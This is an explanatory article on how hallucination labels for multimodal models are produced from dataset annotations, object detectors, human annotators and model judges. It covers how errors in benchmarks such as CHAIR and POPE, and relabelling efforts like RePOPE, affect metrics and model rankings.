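# How hallucination labels are produced for multimodal models, and how their errors limit evaluation

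## What a hallucination label records

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. A reply that describes things the image does not show is usually called a hallucination. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a response inconsistent with the visual input or with established knowledge about the world. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to the image alone, as content that the image contradicts or does not support. A hallucination label records whether a piece of output was judged to be a hallucination. Researchers use these labels to score models and to train hallucination detectors, which predict whether an output is a hallucination.

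The word "hallucination" is older than multimodal models, and its meaning has changed. Computer vision researchers first used it for image sharpening, where the goal was to invent plausible detail. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its use in language research from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text, through summarisation, to almost any fluent statement that is false. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) applied it to captions that name absent objects, such as one that says a woman is sitting on a bench when the image shows no bench. They did not count omissions as hallucinations, because a caption is a summary, and later work mostly keeps this distinction.

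Every label depends on three choices: the unit it applies to, the labelling criterion (the rule for what counts as a hallucination) and the label source (whatever produces the label). In an invented example, a photograph shows a toaster on a kitchen counter, half hidden behind a bread bin and next to a kettle, with a spoon in front of them. There is no knife in the picture. The photographer took it in Lisbon, but nothing in it identifies the city. A model writes the caption "A toaster and a knife next to a kettle in a Lisbon kitchen."

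### The unit

The coarsest unit is the whole response. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a single yes or no for whether it contains any hallucination. The kitchen caption gets a yes because of the knife, and the label doesn't record what the caption got right.

Rohrbach and colleagues' metric, CHAIR, works at two finer levels, the object mention and the sentence:

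- CHAIR-i = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions
- CHAIR-s = sentences with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits each response in its benchmark, MHaluBench, into segments and each segment into single claims. A segment is labeled hallucinated if it contains at least one hallucinated claim, and so is the whole response. Mickus and colleagues use even finer labels, having people highlight the exact characters that are hallucinated.

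Hallucination rates measured over different units, such as object mentions and whole captions, are not comparable. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du et al., 2023) reports CHAIR results for captions from several models. For mPLUG-Owl, 30.2 percent of object mentions were hallucinations, but 76.8 percent of captions contained at least one. Most of this gap arises because a caption contains many mentions and is counted as hallucinated if any of them is wrong. If every mention had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, a caption with ten mentions would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ chance of containing an error, or about 40 percent. Longer responses are therefore more likely to be counted as hallucinated even when the error rate per mention is the same.

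### The labelling criterion

Three criteria are in use, and benchmarks often blend them.

- *Contradicted by the image*: the photograph shows the claim to be wrong.
- *Not supported by the image*: nothing in the photograph establishes the claim.
- *False in the world*: the facts decide, whether or not the photograph shows them.

The mention of a knife fails all three criteria, because the whole counter is in view and holds a spoon but no knife. The mention of Lisbon fails only the second, because the image doesn't show which city it is but doesn't contradict the claim, which is true. If the photo had been taken in Porto, the claim would also fail the third criterion, but still not the first. Mickus and colleagues address the same kind of case when they tell annotators to mark "a beach in Thailand" if the picture shows a generic tropical beach.

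Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, express this distinction in logical notation for text-only question answering, and the notation also works for images. Let R be the reference, here the image, and c a claim in the response. R ⊨ c means that R gives enough evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R conflicts with c. The first criterion marks a response if the image conflicts with at least one claim (R ⊨ ¬c), and the second if the image fails to support at least one claim (R ⊭ c). An image that conflicts with a claim also fails to support it, so the second criterion marks every response that the first does and may mark others. Neither criterion has such a fixed relation to truth in the world. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model that replies, truthfully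 but in conflict with the passage, that Holmes is fictional and has no real address.

Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination assumes some reference for what is true, plus a policy for settling conflicts between sources. A claim can be true, false or unknown relative to that reference, and they count only false claims as hallucinations. If the image is the reference, "Lisbon" is unknown and so is not a hallucination, but under Mickus and colleagues' rule it is one. Neither label seems to be an error, because the two rules measure different things. Marking every unsupported claim tests whether a model sticks to what it can see, but it also penalises correct guesses. Marking only what is false in the world is probably closer to what users care about, but a labeller who has only the photograph cannot apply that rule to "Lisbon".

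MHaluBench annotators mark conflicts with either the image or world knowledge, which combines the first and third criteria. Criteria can also differ within one project. Mickus and colleagues instruct their annotators to mark text "not supported by the image", but their prompt for the model judge defines a hallucination as information that "contradicts the image". Read literally, these instructions would lead to different labels in the Lisbon example even if the annotators and the judge made no mistakes.

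### One caption, four label sources

The oldest source of labels is existing dataset annotations. CHAIR uses MS COCO, a public collection of photographs in which people outlined and named everyday objects and wrote captions. The metric covers 80 kinds of object and uses a list of synonyms to match a caption's words to their names. A mention counts as a hallucination if the object appears in neither the outlines nor the human captions. Suppose the kitchen photograph belongs to such a dataset and its annotators overlooked the half-hidden toaster. CHAIR would then mark "toaster" and "knife" as hallucinations and ignore "kettle" and "Lisbon", which are not among the 80 names. CHAIR-i would be two out of two, or 100 percent, even though only one of the caption's three objects is wrong.

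An object detector is a vision model that locates named objects in an image. Given the words "toaster", "knife" and "kettle", it draws correct boxes around the toaster and the kettle, but it also draws a box around the handle of a spoon and tags it "knife". It therefore marks none of the three objects as hallucinated.

A person working to the not-supported rule marks the knife and Lisbon. The last label source is a model judge, a language or vision-language model with a prompt to assign hallucination labels. With the image in view and the contradiction rule in its prompt, it marks the knife alone. (Some model judges have no image to look at. Kogilathota and colleagues' judge compares the response with a reference answer.)

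| | Dataset annotation | Object detector | Person, "not supported" | Model judge, "contradicted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toaster | hallucinated | passed | passed | passed |
| knife | hallucinated | passed | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| kettle | no label | passed | passed | passed |
| Lisbon | no label | no label | hallucinated | passed |
| whole caption | hallucinated | passed | hallucinated | hallucinated |

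Three of the four agree about the whole caption, but the rows above show that they disagree about individual objects. If the knife were removed from the caption, the dataset annotation would still mark it as hallucinated because of the toaster, which is actually in the image.

That mark on the toaster is a false alarm because the label source marked supported content as hallucinated. The object detector's pass on the knife is a miss because it accepted hallucinated content. Who made the error on Lisbon depends on the criterion. The model judge missed a hallucination under the not-supported rule, while the person raised a false alarm under the contradiction rule. Stating a label source's error rate therefore requires choosing a criterion first.

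Real captions produce the same kind of split. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a metric of the same name, gives an example caption in which "baseball player" and "bat" are hallucinations. CHAIR, which uses a fixed list of objects, misses both, while ALOHa, which has no such list, flags them. The choice of source can also change a model's score. Li and colleagues' benchmark POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?". On its hardest version, MiniGPT-4 scored 71.37 when the questions were built from COCO's human annotations, and 62.70 when they were built from the output of a segmentation tool, which finds and outlines objects automatically. Part of that drop may come from the questions themselves, since a new list of objects also changes which objects they can cover.

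### Measuring the errors

Suppose a careful team has established the truth for 1,000 object mentions, and 100 of them are hallucinations. That share, 10 percent, is the prevalence. A label source then goes over the same mentions. It marks 90 of the 100 hallucinations and misses 10, and it raises 45 false alarms among the 900 supported mentions. The standard measures follow from those counts:

- Miss rate: misses ÷ all true hallucinations = 10/100 = 10 percent.
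- False alarm rate: false alarms ÷ all supported mentions = 45/900 = 5 percent.
- Precision: correct marks ÷ all marks = 90/135 = 67 percent.
- Recall: correct marks ÷ all true hallucinations = 90/100 = 90 percent, which is one minus the miss rate.
- F1: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.77.

Supported mentions are so common that a third of the marks are wrong, even though the source wrongly marks only one supported mention in twenty. If half of 1,000 mentions were hallucinated and both error rates stayed the same, the source would make 450 correct marks and 25 false alarms, for a precision of 95 percent. Precision and F1 figures from two datasets are therefore weak evidence of which label source is better unless the prevalence of hallucination is similar in both.

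Many hallucination detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a warning. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that choice. It equals the chance that a randomly picked hallucinated item gets a higher score than a randomly picked supported one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that supported items tend to score higher than hallucinated ones.

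When no careful team exists to supply the truth, researchers compare label sources with each other. Raw agreement flatters them, because two labellers who both pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeller marks. In the example above, the team and the label source agree on 90 + 855 = 945 mentions, so pₒ = 0.945. The team marks 10 percent of mentions and the source marks 13.5 percent. If they marked at random at those rates, they would both mark 0.10 × 0.135 = 0.0135 of the mentions and both pass 0.90 × 0.865 = 0.7785, so pₑ = 0.792. Kappa is then 0.153/0.208, or 0.74. For comparison, Valjakka and colleagues report 0.808 between two people labelling 300 text answers.

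Kappa also depends on the share of mentions that are hallucinated. If that share is half and the two error rates stay the same, raw agreement falls slightly, to 92.5 percent, while kappa rises to 0.85. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, and it can handle more than two labellers.

### Which class is positive

Precision, recall and F1 depend on which answer counts as "positive", and the field has no single convention. In POPE and its relabelled version, *RePOPE* (2025), the positive class is "yes, the object is present". For hallucination detectors, it is normally "hallucinated". A false positive in POPE is therefore a hallucination in which the model affirms an absent object, while a false positive from a detector is a sound response wrongly flagged as hallucinated.

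The convention can give a very bad model a mediocre score. In one POPE setting, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question. Half the questions concern absent objects, so the model hallucinated on all of those, yet it got a recall of 100 and an F1 of 66.67. Its recall would be zero if "absent" were the positive class. POPE's F1 also drops when a model denies an object that is there, which under the usual definition is an omission, not a hallucination.

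MHaluBench reports F1 with "hallucinatory" as the positive class and again with "non-hallucinatory" as the positive class. Google's Gemini, checking claims about images with no worked examples in its prompt, scored 55.95 on the first measure and 68.61 on the second, for the same claims and answers. The first score is more relevant to catching hallucinations, of which Gemini found only 42 percent.

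### Two uses of the same labels

Researchers score a model by averaging many labels into one number, such as the share of object mentions that are hallucinations. When they train or score a hallucination detector, they use each label as the correct answer for one item. POPE serves the first purpose and MHaluBench the second, though material from one is sometimes reused for the other. Kogilathota and colleagues took 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including 1,230 from POPE, and ran eight vision-language models on them. A model judge labelled every response, and those labels became the targets for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations before it generates any text. The best probes predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of about 0.93.

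Label errors can cancel by chance in a measured rate. For example, 45 false alarms and 45 misses among the 1,000 mentions above would leave the measured prevalence at exactly 10 percent. But a probe trained on those labels would still have 90 wrong targets to learn from.

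## Labels inherited from image datasets

COCO's annotators outlined objects so that researchers could train and test object detectors, and they were never asked to judge whether a model's caption was true. CHAIR and POPE derive hallucination labels from these annotations, and both assume that an object the annotators did not record is not in the image. *RePOPE* explains this assumption by noting that COCO's annotators were supposed to check every image for all 80 categories, and it measures how often the assumption fails.

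### How CHAIR labels a caption

Rohrbach and colleagues produce a CHAIR label in three steps:

1. Split the caption into words and make each word singular.
2. Look each word up in a synonym list that leads to one of COCO's 80 categories. "Player" becomes "person". Compounds such as "hot dog" count as one object, so that "dog" does not count as well. Words that lead to no category drop out.
3. Put the human-written captions through steps 1 and 2, add the outlined categories, and mark every mention that is missing from this collection.

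The captions of 2018 were single sentences, so CHAIR-s counted sentences. For newer models, which write several, Li and colleagues count whole captions instead.

Suppose the invented caption "Two players in orange shirts eat hot dogs at a table" describes its photograph correctly. The synonym list turns it into four mentions: person, orange (the fruit), hot dog and dining table. It ignores "shirts" because COCO has no such category. The annotators outlined the people and the hot dogs but not the table, because it is a side table and the COCO category is "dining table". One of the human captions says "table", so step 3 adds it. Only "orange" is missing from the collection, so CHAIR-i is 1/4, or 25 percent, even though the caption has no hallucinations. With the outlines alone, it would be 50 percent.

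Rohrbach and colleagues cite tables to explain why they use both object outlines and human captions. People call coffee tables and side tables "table", and they often leave objects out of their captions. Using only one source raised the measured hallucination rates, and the team judged the higher rates incorrect. But if either source wrongly records an object, the metric misses the error in every model that hallucinates it.

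Even with both sources, all but one of the captioning models hallucinated "dining table" more often than any other object. Rohrbach and colleagues attribute this to language habits, since "sitting" and "top" often come just before it. That is plausible, but a category with such unclear boundaries will also produce false alarms, and CHAIR's counts cannot separate the two explanations.

### How POPE labels a question

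Li and colleagues criticized CHAIR because nobody had adapted its matching rules to the way newer models write, and because its scores depend heavily on the prompt. With four different prompts asking the model LLaVA for a short description, CHAIR-i ranged from 10.5 to 18.8. They therefore designed POPE to question the model about one object at a time instead of scoring captions.

Its standard version uses 500 images from COCO's validation set, each with more than three annotated objects (*RePOPE* gives the condition as at least three). Each image gets six questions. Three ask about objects that the annotators outlined, and the right answer is "yes". The other three ask about categories that they did not outline, and the right answer is "no". Li and colleagues choose the absent objects in three ways, which give three subsets:

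- *Random*: any categories that the annotators did not mark in this image.
- *Popular*: the three most frequent categories in the whole dataset that they did not mark in this image.
- *Adversarial*: the three unmarked categories that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of asking about skis in a snowboard scene.

Each subset has 3,000 questions, and the answer to half of them is "yes". The same 1,500 "yes" questions appear in all three subsets, so an error in one of them counts three times in any average over the subsets.

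Popular and adversarial sampling target known weaknesses. Li and colleagues examined captions from four models and found that, on average, between 42 and 55 percent of the hallucinated objects in an image were among COCO's ten most frequent objects.

The POPE paper also tested whether POPE is less sensitive to wording than CHAIR. Over four versions of the question, LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78, against 3.22 for CHAIR-i. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95 percent of the questions in every subset, and a model that always says "yes" scores about 66.7 however the question is worded. LLaVA's four scores lay between 66.67 and 68.65. Better evidence for the question format is that MiniGPT-4 said "yes" to 961 of the 1,034 objects it had mentioned when describing the images, though this doesn't show that the labels are correct.

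POPE takes its labels from the outlines alone, without the human captions that Rohrbach and colleagues had found necessary. For the hot dog photograph, the labeled answer to "Is there a dining table in the image?" would be "no", and a model's "yes" would count as a hallucination.

### Where the labels go wrong

The relabelling for *RePOPE* found objects that annotators had missed: people in the background or behind glass, chairs half hidden by a tennis player, and a small strip of carrot in coleslaw. When a model correctly says that one of these objects is present, POPE counts the answer as a hallucination. CHAIR often will too, because few people would mention a strip of carrot in a caption.

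Lookalikes cause the opposite error, where an object is labelled as present when it is not. COCO's annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. A model that reports a laptop where there is only a mouse and keyboard has hallucinated, but both benchmarks count the laptop as correct. POPE also marks a model wrong for correctly saying there is no laptop.

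Models make some of the same mistakes as the annotators. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, collected typical hallucinations, including a plate that a model mistook for a bowl and a laptop that it inferred from a keyboard. They also found a plate that is labelled a bowl in POPE. Label errors like this are most likely to hide hallucinations in the cases where models are most prone to them.

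Some categories have no firm boundary. It is unclear, for example, whether a teddy bear is a bear, a motorcycle is a motorised bicycle, or an airport vehicle is a car. COCO's annotators answered such questions differently from one image to the next, so a model will disagree with some of the labels whichever policy it consistently follows.

CHAIR's word matching adds its own errors. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* that the matching ignores context. They left "orange" out of their main results because CHAIR kept counting the colour as the fruit.

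Finally, most kinds of object are not among COCO's 80 categories, so CHAIR does not check for them and POPE has no questions about them. COCO also lacks some kinds of image that mislead models about objects in the listed categories. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a web-scale image collection for pictures that fool models and found that PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, wrongly detected an apple in photographs of colourful wellington boots. "Apple" is a COCO category, but the COCO pictures most similar to these photographs did not trigger the mistake.

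They built a harder benchmark from what they found. On it, three open-weight models correctly denied absent objects 48.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 96.0 percent on POPE. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because two other models had already failed on every absent-object image in the new benchmark. Still, a model can answer nearly all of POPE's "no" questions correctly and hallucinate often elsewhere.

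### What relabelling found

For *RePOPE*, two people re-examined all 500 images and decided by consensus whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous. The table gives the results as shares of POPE's original labels.

| POPE's label | Subset | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | all three (same questions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| no | random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
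| no | popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| no | adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| no | average | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Fewer than four in five "yes" labels were confirmed when rechecked. A much larger share of the "no" labels were confirmed, probably because most categories are absent from most pictures. When POPE picks an object at random, the object is unlikely to be in the picture, so annotators will rarely have overlooked it. Popular and adversarial sampling pick objects that are more likely to be present, so annotators will have missed more of them. *RePOPE* describes the errors as increasing from random to popular to adversarial. This is true of wrong and ambiguous labels together (1.6, 7.0 and 9.5 percent), but labels that are clearly wrong are slightly more common in the popular subset than in the adversarial one.

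The corrected benchmark reverses the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. Its random subset has 2,774 questions, 1,159 with the answer "yes" and 1,615 with the answer "no", down from 3,000 that were evenly balanced. Accuracy on the two versions is therefore hard to compare. *RePOPE* also reports only the consensus of its two labellers, with no agreement statistic, and dropping the ambiguous questions leaves only relatively clear cases. All of the benchmark's images contain several annotated objects, so the error rates may not hold for COCO as a whole.

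### Why the rankings moved

*RePOPE* scores 17 open-weight models on both sets of labels. On the random subset, false positives (absent objects that a model affirms) nearly doubled for most models, and the increase ranged from 1.5 to 3.1 times. Almost none of that subset's "no" labels were wrong, but *RePOPE* changed about 140 of its "yes" labels to "no". When a model answered "yes" to one of those questions, for example by calling a scooter a motorcycle, POPE counted the answer as correct, and *RePOPE* counts it as a false positive.

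The adversarial subset gained the same 140 questions, but it also lost about 140 of its original "no" questions, roughly 30 because the object was in the image and 110 because they were ambiguous. Many of the "yes" answers that POPE had counted as hallucinations were answers to these lost questions, so false positives fell slightly overall, for example from 361 to 317 for InternVL2.5-26B.

The ranking by F1 changed far more than the rankings by precision or recall. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth on mean F1, while Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. F1 can be written in terms of counts as

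F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the present objects that the model affirms, FP the false positives, and FN the present objects that it denies. The counts in the next table are averages over the three subsets.

| Model and labels | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | Mean F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, POPE | 1,402 | 217 | 98 | 87.1% | 93.5% | 90.1% | 1 |
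| InternVL2.5-26B, RePOPE | 1,168 | 215 | 12 | 84.8% | 99.0% | 91.3% | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B, POPE | 1,294 | 86 | 206 | 93.9% | 86.3% | 89.9% | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B, RePOPE | 1,124 | 84 | 56 | 93.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 1 |

InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" more readily than Ovis2-4B and has higher recall but lower precision on both sets of labels, though the sizes of the gaps change. Under POPE's labels, Ovis2-4B has 206 false negatives (FN), meaning "no" answers about objects labeled as present. At least 160 of these answers concerned objects that were absent or doubtful. Without these counted as errors, its total of false positives (FP) and false negatives falls from 292 to 140. InternVL2.5-26B had only 98 false negatives, so relabeling could remove fewer of them, and its false positives hardly changed. Its total falls from 315 to 227.

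After relabeling, the five models that had answered "yes" most often on POPE all dropped in the ranking, and the six that had answered "yes" least often all rose. Because 9.3 percent of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8 percent were debatable, POPE had in effect rewarded models for answering "yes". The original ranking was also fragile, since only 1.4 points of mean F1 separated the first model from the twelfth.

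### Errors among the apparent hallucinations

The 1.7 percent error rate for "no" labels understates their effect on hallucination counts, because it is an average over all "no" questions, while a count depends only on the few where the model answered "yes". Augustin and colleagues checked those cases for PaliGemma, which answered "yes" to 137 of POPE's 4,500 "no" questions. The object was present in 35 of the 137 images (25.5 percent), and another 31 (22.6 percent) were ambiguous. That leaves 71 clear hallucinations, about half the number obtained with POPE's labels.

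Both figures can be right. A good model answers "yes" mainly when it detects the object, so its apparent hallucinations are concentrated in questions where the annotators missed something. Label errors therefore make up a larger share of apparent hallucinations for better models. In 2023, when some models answered "yes" to nearly every question, label errors accounted for a small share of apparent hallucinations.

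The second kind of figure is probably more relevant to CHAIR. CHAIR checks only the objects that a model mentions, so its false alarms should also be concentrated where a model mentions a real object that the annotators missed. Its use of human captions should reduce the problem, but we can't determine by how much from POPE's figures.

Two of the three people behind *DASH* also produced *RePOPE*, so the two relabellings are not fully independent. Lin and colleagues made an earlier, independent correction of POPE in 2024 while testing a method in which models debate their answers. Besides the plate, they found a computer monitor labelled as a TV and confusion between carriages and cars. They removed cases they thought even people could not settle, such as a possible dining table with nothing on it but a bag. On the random subset of POPE-R, their corrected version, GPT-4o's recall rose from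 78.2 to 89.5 percent and its precision fell from 92.1 to 89.6, the same pattern that *RePOPE* later found. The F1 gain from their debate method with Google's Gemini also grew, from 3.0 points to 4.0, so the faulty labels had made the improvement look smaller than it was.

Lin and colleagues give no error rate, but their scores contain some information about one. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, the share of questions whose right answer is "yes" must be

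π = (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R)

For GPT-4o on the original random subset, this gives a "yes" share of 50 percent, as it should. On POPE-R, where A = 0.912, P = 0.896 and R = 0.8945, it gives 42 percent, and the Gemini scores give the same value. The share in *RePOPE*'s random subset is 41.8 percent. The match suggests that the two teams found problems on a similar scale, mostly among the "yes" labels, although they could have reached the same share by changing different questions.

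### Which labels researchers used in 2026

The corrected labels have been public since 2025, but much of the work published in 2026 still relies on the originals. For POPE, the number of questions often shows which labels were used, because each original subset has 3,000 questions and every corrected one has fewer than 2,800. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results on 3,000 questions from the popular subset. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), which evaluates a hallucination detector, uses 9,000 questions, the total for the three original subsets. It adds 9,000 more from Pascal VOC, an older dataset with only 20 categories, and again treats the annotations as correct. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) also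 describes its test as the standard COCO version.

Other versions of POPE include questions from datasets besides COCO. *Beyond Logits* (2026) uses over 20,000 questions from COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA to test a method for reducing hallucination. *RePOPE* corrects labels only for the COCO questions, so switching to its labels would leave the A-OKVQA and GQA labels unchecked.

CHAIR has no such replacement. *RePOPE* covers only the objects that POPE asks about in 500 images, and CHAIR needs labels for all 80 categories in every image it uses. *SAGE* (2026) uses CHAIR to score captions for 500 random images from COCO's validation set, which it calls standard practice. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with CHAIR, also uses the metric to evaluate a hallucination detector on COCO. Chen, Yang and colleagues use CHAIR labels for 5,000 images, but more carefully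 than most. They removed known problem words, repeated their experiments with labels that take context into account, and report that their conclusions held.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, describes another safeguard. Researchers often compute CHAIR for human captions as well, to see how much apparent hallucination comes from the annotations. This works only if the caption being tested was not used to build the ground truth. Rohrbach and colleagues' rule counts every object mentioned in an image's human captions as present, so any of those captions would always score zero.

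COCO's annotations are still used to build new training sets and benchmarks. *Logit Lens Supervision* turns them into about 160,000 POPE-style training questions, half with the answer "yes". If the error rate *RePOPE* found in POPE's "yes" labels applied here too, about 7,400 of these "yes" answers would be wrong. A model that learned to repeat such errors could even score higher on POPE, whose labels contain the same kind of error.

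In November 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues built a benchmark from 2,000 COCO images (*CONCOR*, 2026). Each image has five candidate objects, and those labelled as hallucinated are categories that the annotators did not mark in it. Two of the four rules for choosing these categories favour objects that often appear alongside those in the image. In POPE's adversarial subset, which uses a similar rule, 9.5 percent of the "no" labels were wrong or ambiguous.

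## Labels made by object detectors

Dataset annotations cover only the images in the dataset, and COCO's cover only 80 object categories. An open-vocabulary object detector searches any image for any object named in words. Researchers use these detectors to label captions of new photographs without annotators. If a caption mentions an object that the detector doesn't find, the mention counts as a hallucination.

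### From caption to label

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, labelled captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote for 2,000 images. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model lists the objects that the caption mentions. Its prompt tells it to leave out uncertain ones, such as those introduced by "possibly".
2. Three tools search the image for each object and return confidence scores. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World are open-vocabulary object detectors, and TagCLIP scores how well a word matches different regions of the image.
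3. A formula turns the three scores into an estimated probability that the object is present.
4. Objects with a low probability count as hallucinated. So does every word of the sentence around them, except phrases that name an object judged to be present.

Simpler pipelines use one object detector and a fixed confidence threshold.

Errors can start in step 1. A pipeline that searches for people and finds none will mark a hallucination in "a bench for people to sit on", even though the phrase doesn't mean that anyone is in the picture. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, counted mentions like this, along with denials ("no cars are visible"), guesses and objects that appear only in a picture or logo. These mentions made up 1.3 percent of LLaVA-1.5's object mentions and between 4.2 and 5.0 percent for four newer models. CHAIR, which also treats every mention as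 a claim that the object is present, counted about half of these mentions as hallucinations.

This matters more for the newer models because they hallucinate less. Of 100 object mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about six are real hallucinations and five make no claim. If half of those five were marked as hallucinations, they would add two or three false alarms to the six real cases.

### What the threshold trades off

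An object detector gives each box a confidence score, and an object counts as present if its highest-scoring box reaches a chosen threshold. If the detector fails to detect an object in the image, a correct mention of that object is labeled a hallucination, which is a false alarm. If it mistakes something else for the object, such as a spoon handle for a knife, a hallucinated mention of a knife is labeled correct, which is a miss. Raising the threshold removes spurious boxes but also loses real objects, so it produces fewer misses and more false alarms.

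An object detector has more chances to flag a correct mention as a hallucination than to miss a hallucination, because most mentions are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 mentions are hallucinated, and the detector misses 15 percent of present objects and reports 5 percent of absent ones as present. It wrongly flags 135 of the 900 correct mentions and rightly flags 95 of the 100 hallucinations. In total it flags 230 mentions, or 23 percent, and 59 percent of those flags are wrong.

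In general, if h is the share of mentions that are hallucinated, m the share of present objects missed and s the share of absent objects "detected", then

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − h)m / [(1 − h)m + h(1 − s)]

The next table changes one thing at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Hallucinated | Present objects missed | Absent objects "detected" | Mentions flagged | Flags that are wrong |
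|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 15% | 5% | 23% | 59% |
| Lower threshold | 10% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 36% |
| Better captioning model | 5% | 15% | 5% | 19% | 75% |

The lower threshold brings the flagged share close to the true 10 percent, but it misses 20 hallucinations instead of 5. In the last row, the captioning model hallucinates half as often, but the flagged share falls only from 23 to 19 percent. As with POPE's labels, the share of flags that are wrong grows as the model improves.

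### Measured error rates

Tests by Sun and colleagues help show whether 15 and 5 percent are realistic. They ran their tools on 4,626 mentions from M-HalDetect, a dataset in which people had marked passages of model-written captions as accurate or inaccurate. Half of the mentions came from inaccurate passages. The error rates in the first four rows below follow from the accuracy and recall they report.

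| Label source | Tested on | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | M-HalDetect mentions | 24% | 35% |
| YOLO-World | M-HalDetect mentions | 34% | 22% |
| TagCLIP | M-HalDetect mentions | 43% | 20% |
| All three combined | M-HalDetect mentions | 29% | 22% |
| Woodpecker | POPE, random | 22% | 5% |
| Woodpecker | POPE, adversarial | 21% | 17% |
| UniHD with GPT-4V | MHaluBench claims | 22% | 15% |

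These false alarm rates are all higher than the 15 percent in the illustration. But the miss rates in the first four rows are probably too high, because M-HalDetect's annotators marked passages as inaccurate for any kind of error. A real dog described as the wrong colour could enter the test as a hallucinated dog, and an object detector that found the dog would be counted as missing a hallucination.

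The formula from step 3 shows how little a failed search proves:

logit(p) = −1.73 + 2.67 × YOLO-World + 1.61 × Grounding DINO + 2.27 × TagCLIP

Here p is the probability that the object is present, logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and each tool's name stands for its confidence score. If all three scores are zero, p is 15 percent. But Sun and colleagues fitted the formula to a balanced set, in which half the mentions were hallucinated. The original data had 10,793 accurate mentions and 2,313 hallucinated ones. Adjusting for that mix raises p to about 45 percent, so an object that none of the three tools can find is nearly as likely to be present as absent.

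The rows for *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) come from a system that corrects hallucinations in text a model has already written. A language model picks out the main objects and writes questions about them. Grounding DINO checks whether the objects exist and how many there are, and a separate visual question-answering model handles attributes such as colour. A language model then rewrites the text to fit the answers.

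Woodpecker was tested on 300 POPE questions per setting. In the setting where absent objects were chosen at random, mPLUG-Owl wrongly affirmed 106 of 150 absent objects before correction and 8 afterwards. It also affirmed fewer of the 150 present objects after correction, 117 instead of 142. The other three models started from very different scores, but after correction they all affirmed 77 to 79 percent of present objects in this setting. The corrected answers therefore seem to depend mostly on Woodpecker's tools, which makes them a fair test of those tools. Some of the 22 percent of "present" objects that the corrected mPLUG-Owl denied may have been absent or doubtful, since POPE's labels contain such errors.

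Chen and colleagues built the hallucination detector UniHD and tested it on MHaluBench. A vision-language model selects tools to check each claim. Grounding DINO supplies boxes for objects, while other tools read text in the image and search the web. The model then uses the tools' output and the image to label the claim, so a missing box does not by itself determine the label.

Comparing UniHD with the same model given two worked examples in its prompt but no tools gives a rough idea of what the tools add. With GPT-4V, misses fell from 20 percent without tools to 15 percent with them, while false alarms rose slightly, from 21.7 to 22.3 percent. Gemini showed the same pattern. More than half of the claims in this test are hallucinated, and 83 percent of the flags are correct. If only 10 percent of claims were hallucinated, the same error rates would mean that only about 30 percent of the flags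 were correct.

For the version of POPE built on automatic segmentation, Li and colleagues compared models' scores instead of checking the labels. They report that the models mostly kept their order, which is true for accuracy. But on the adversarial subset, LLaVA overtook MiniGPT-4 on F1, the paper's main metric (66.38 to 62.70), even though LLaVA answered "yes" to 99 percent of the questions.

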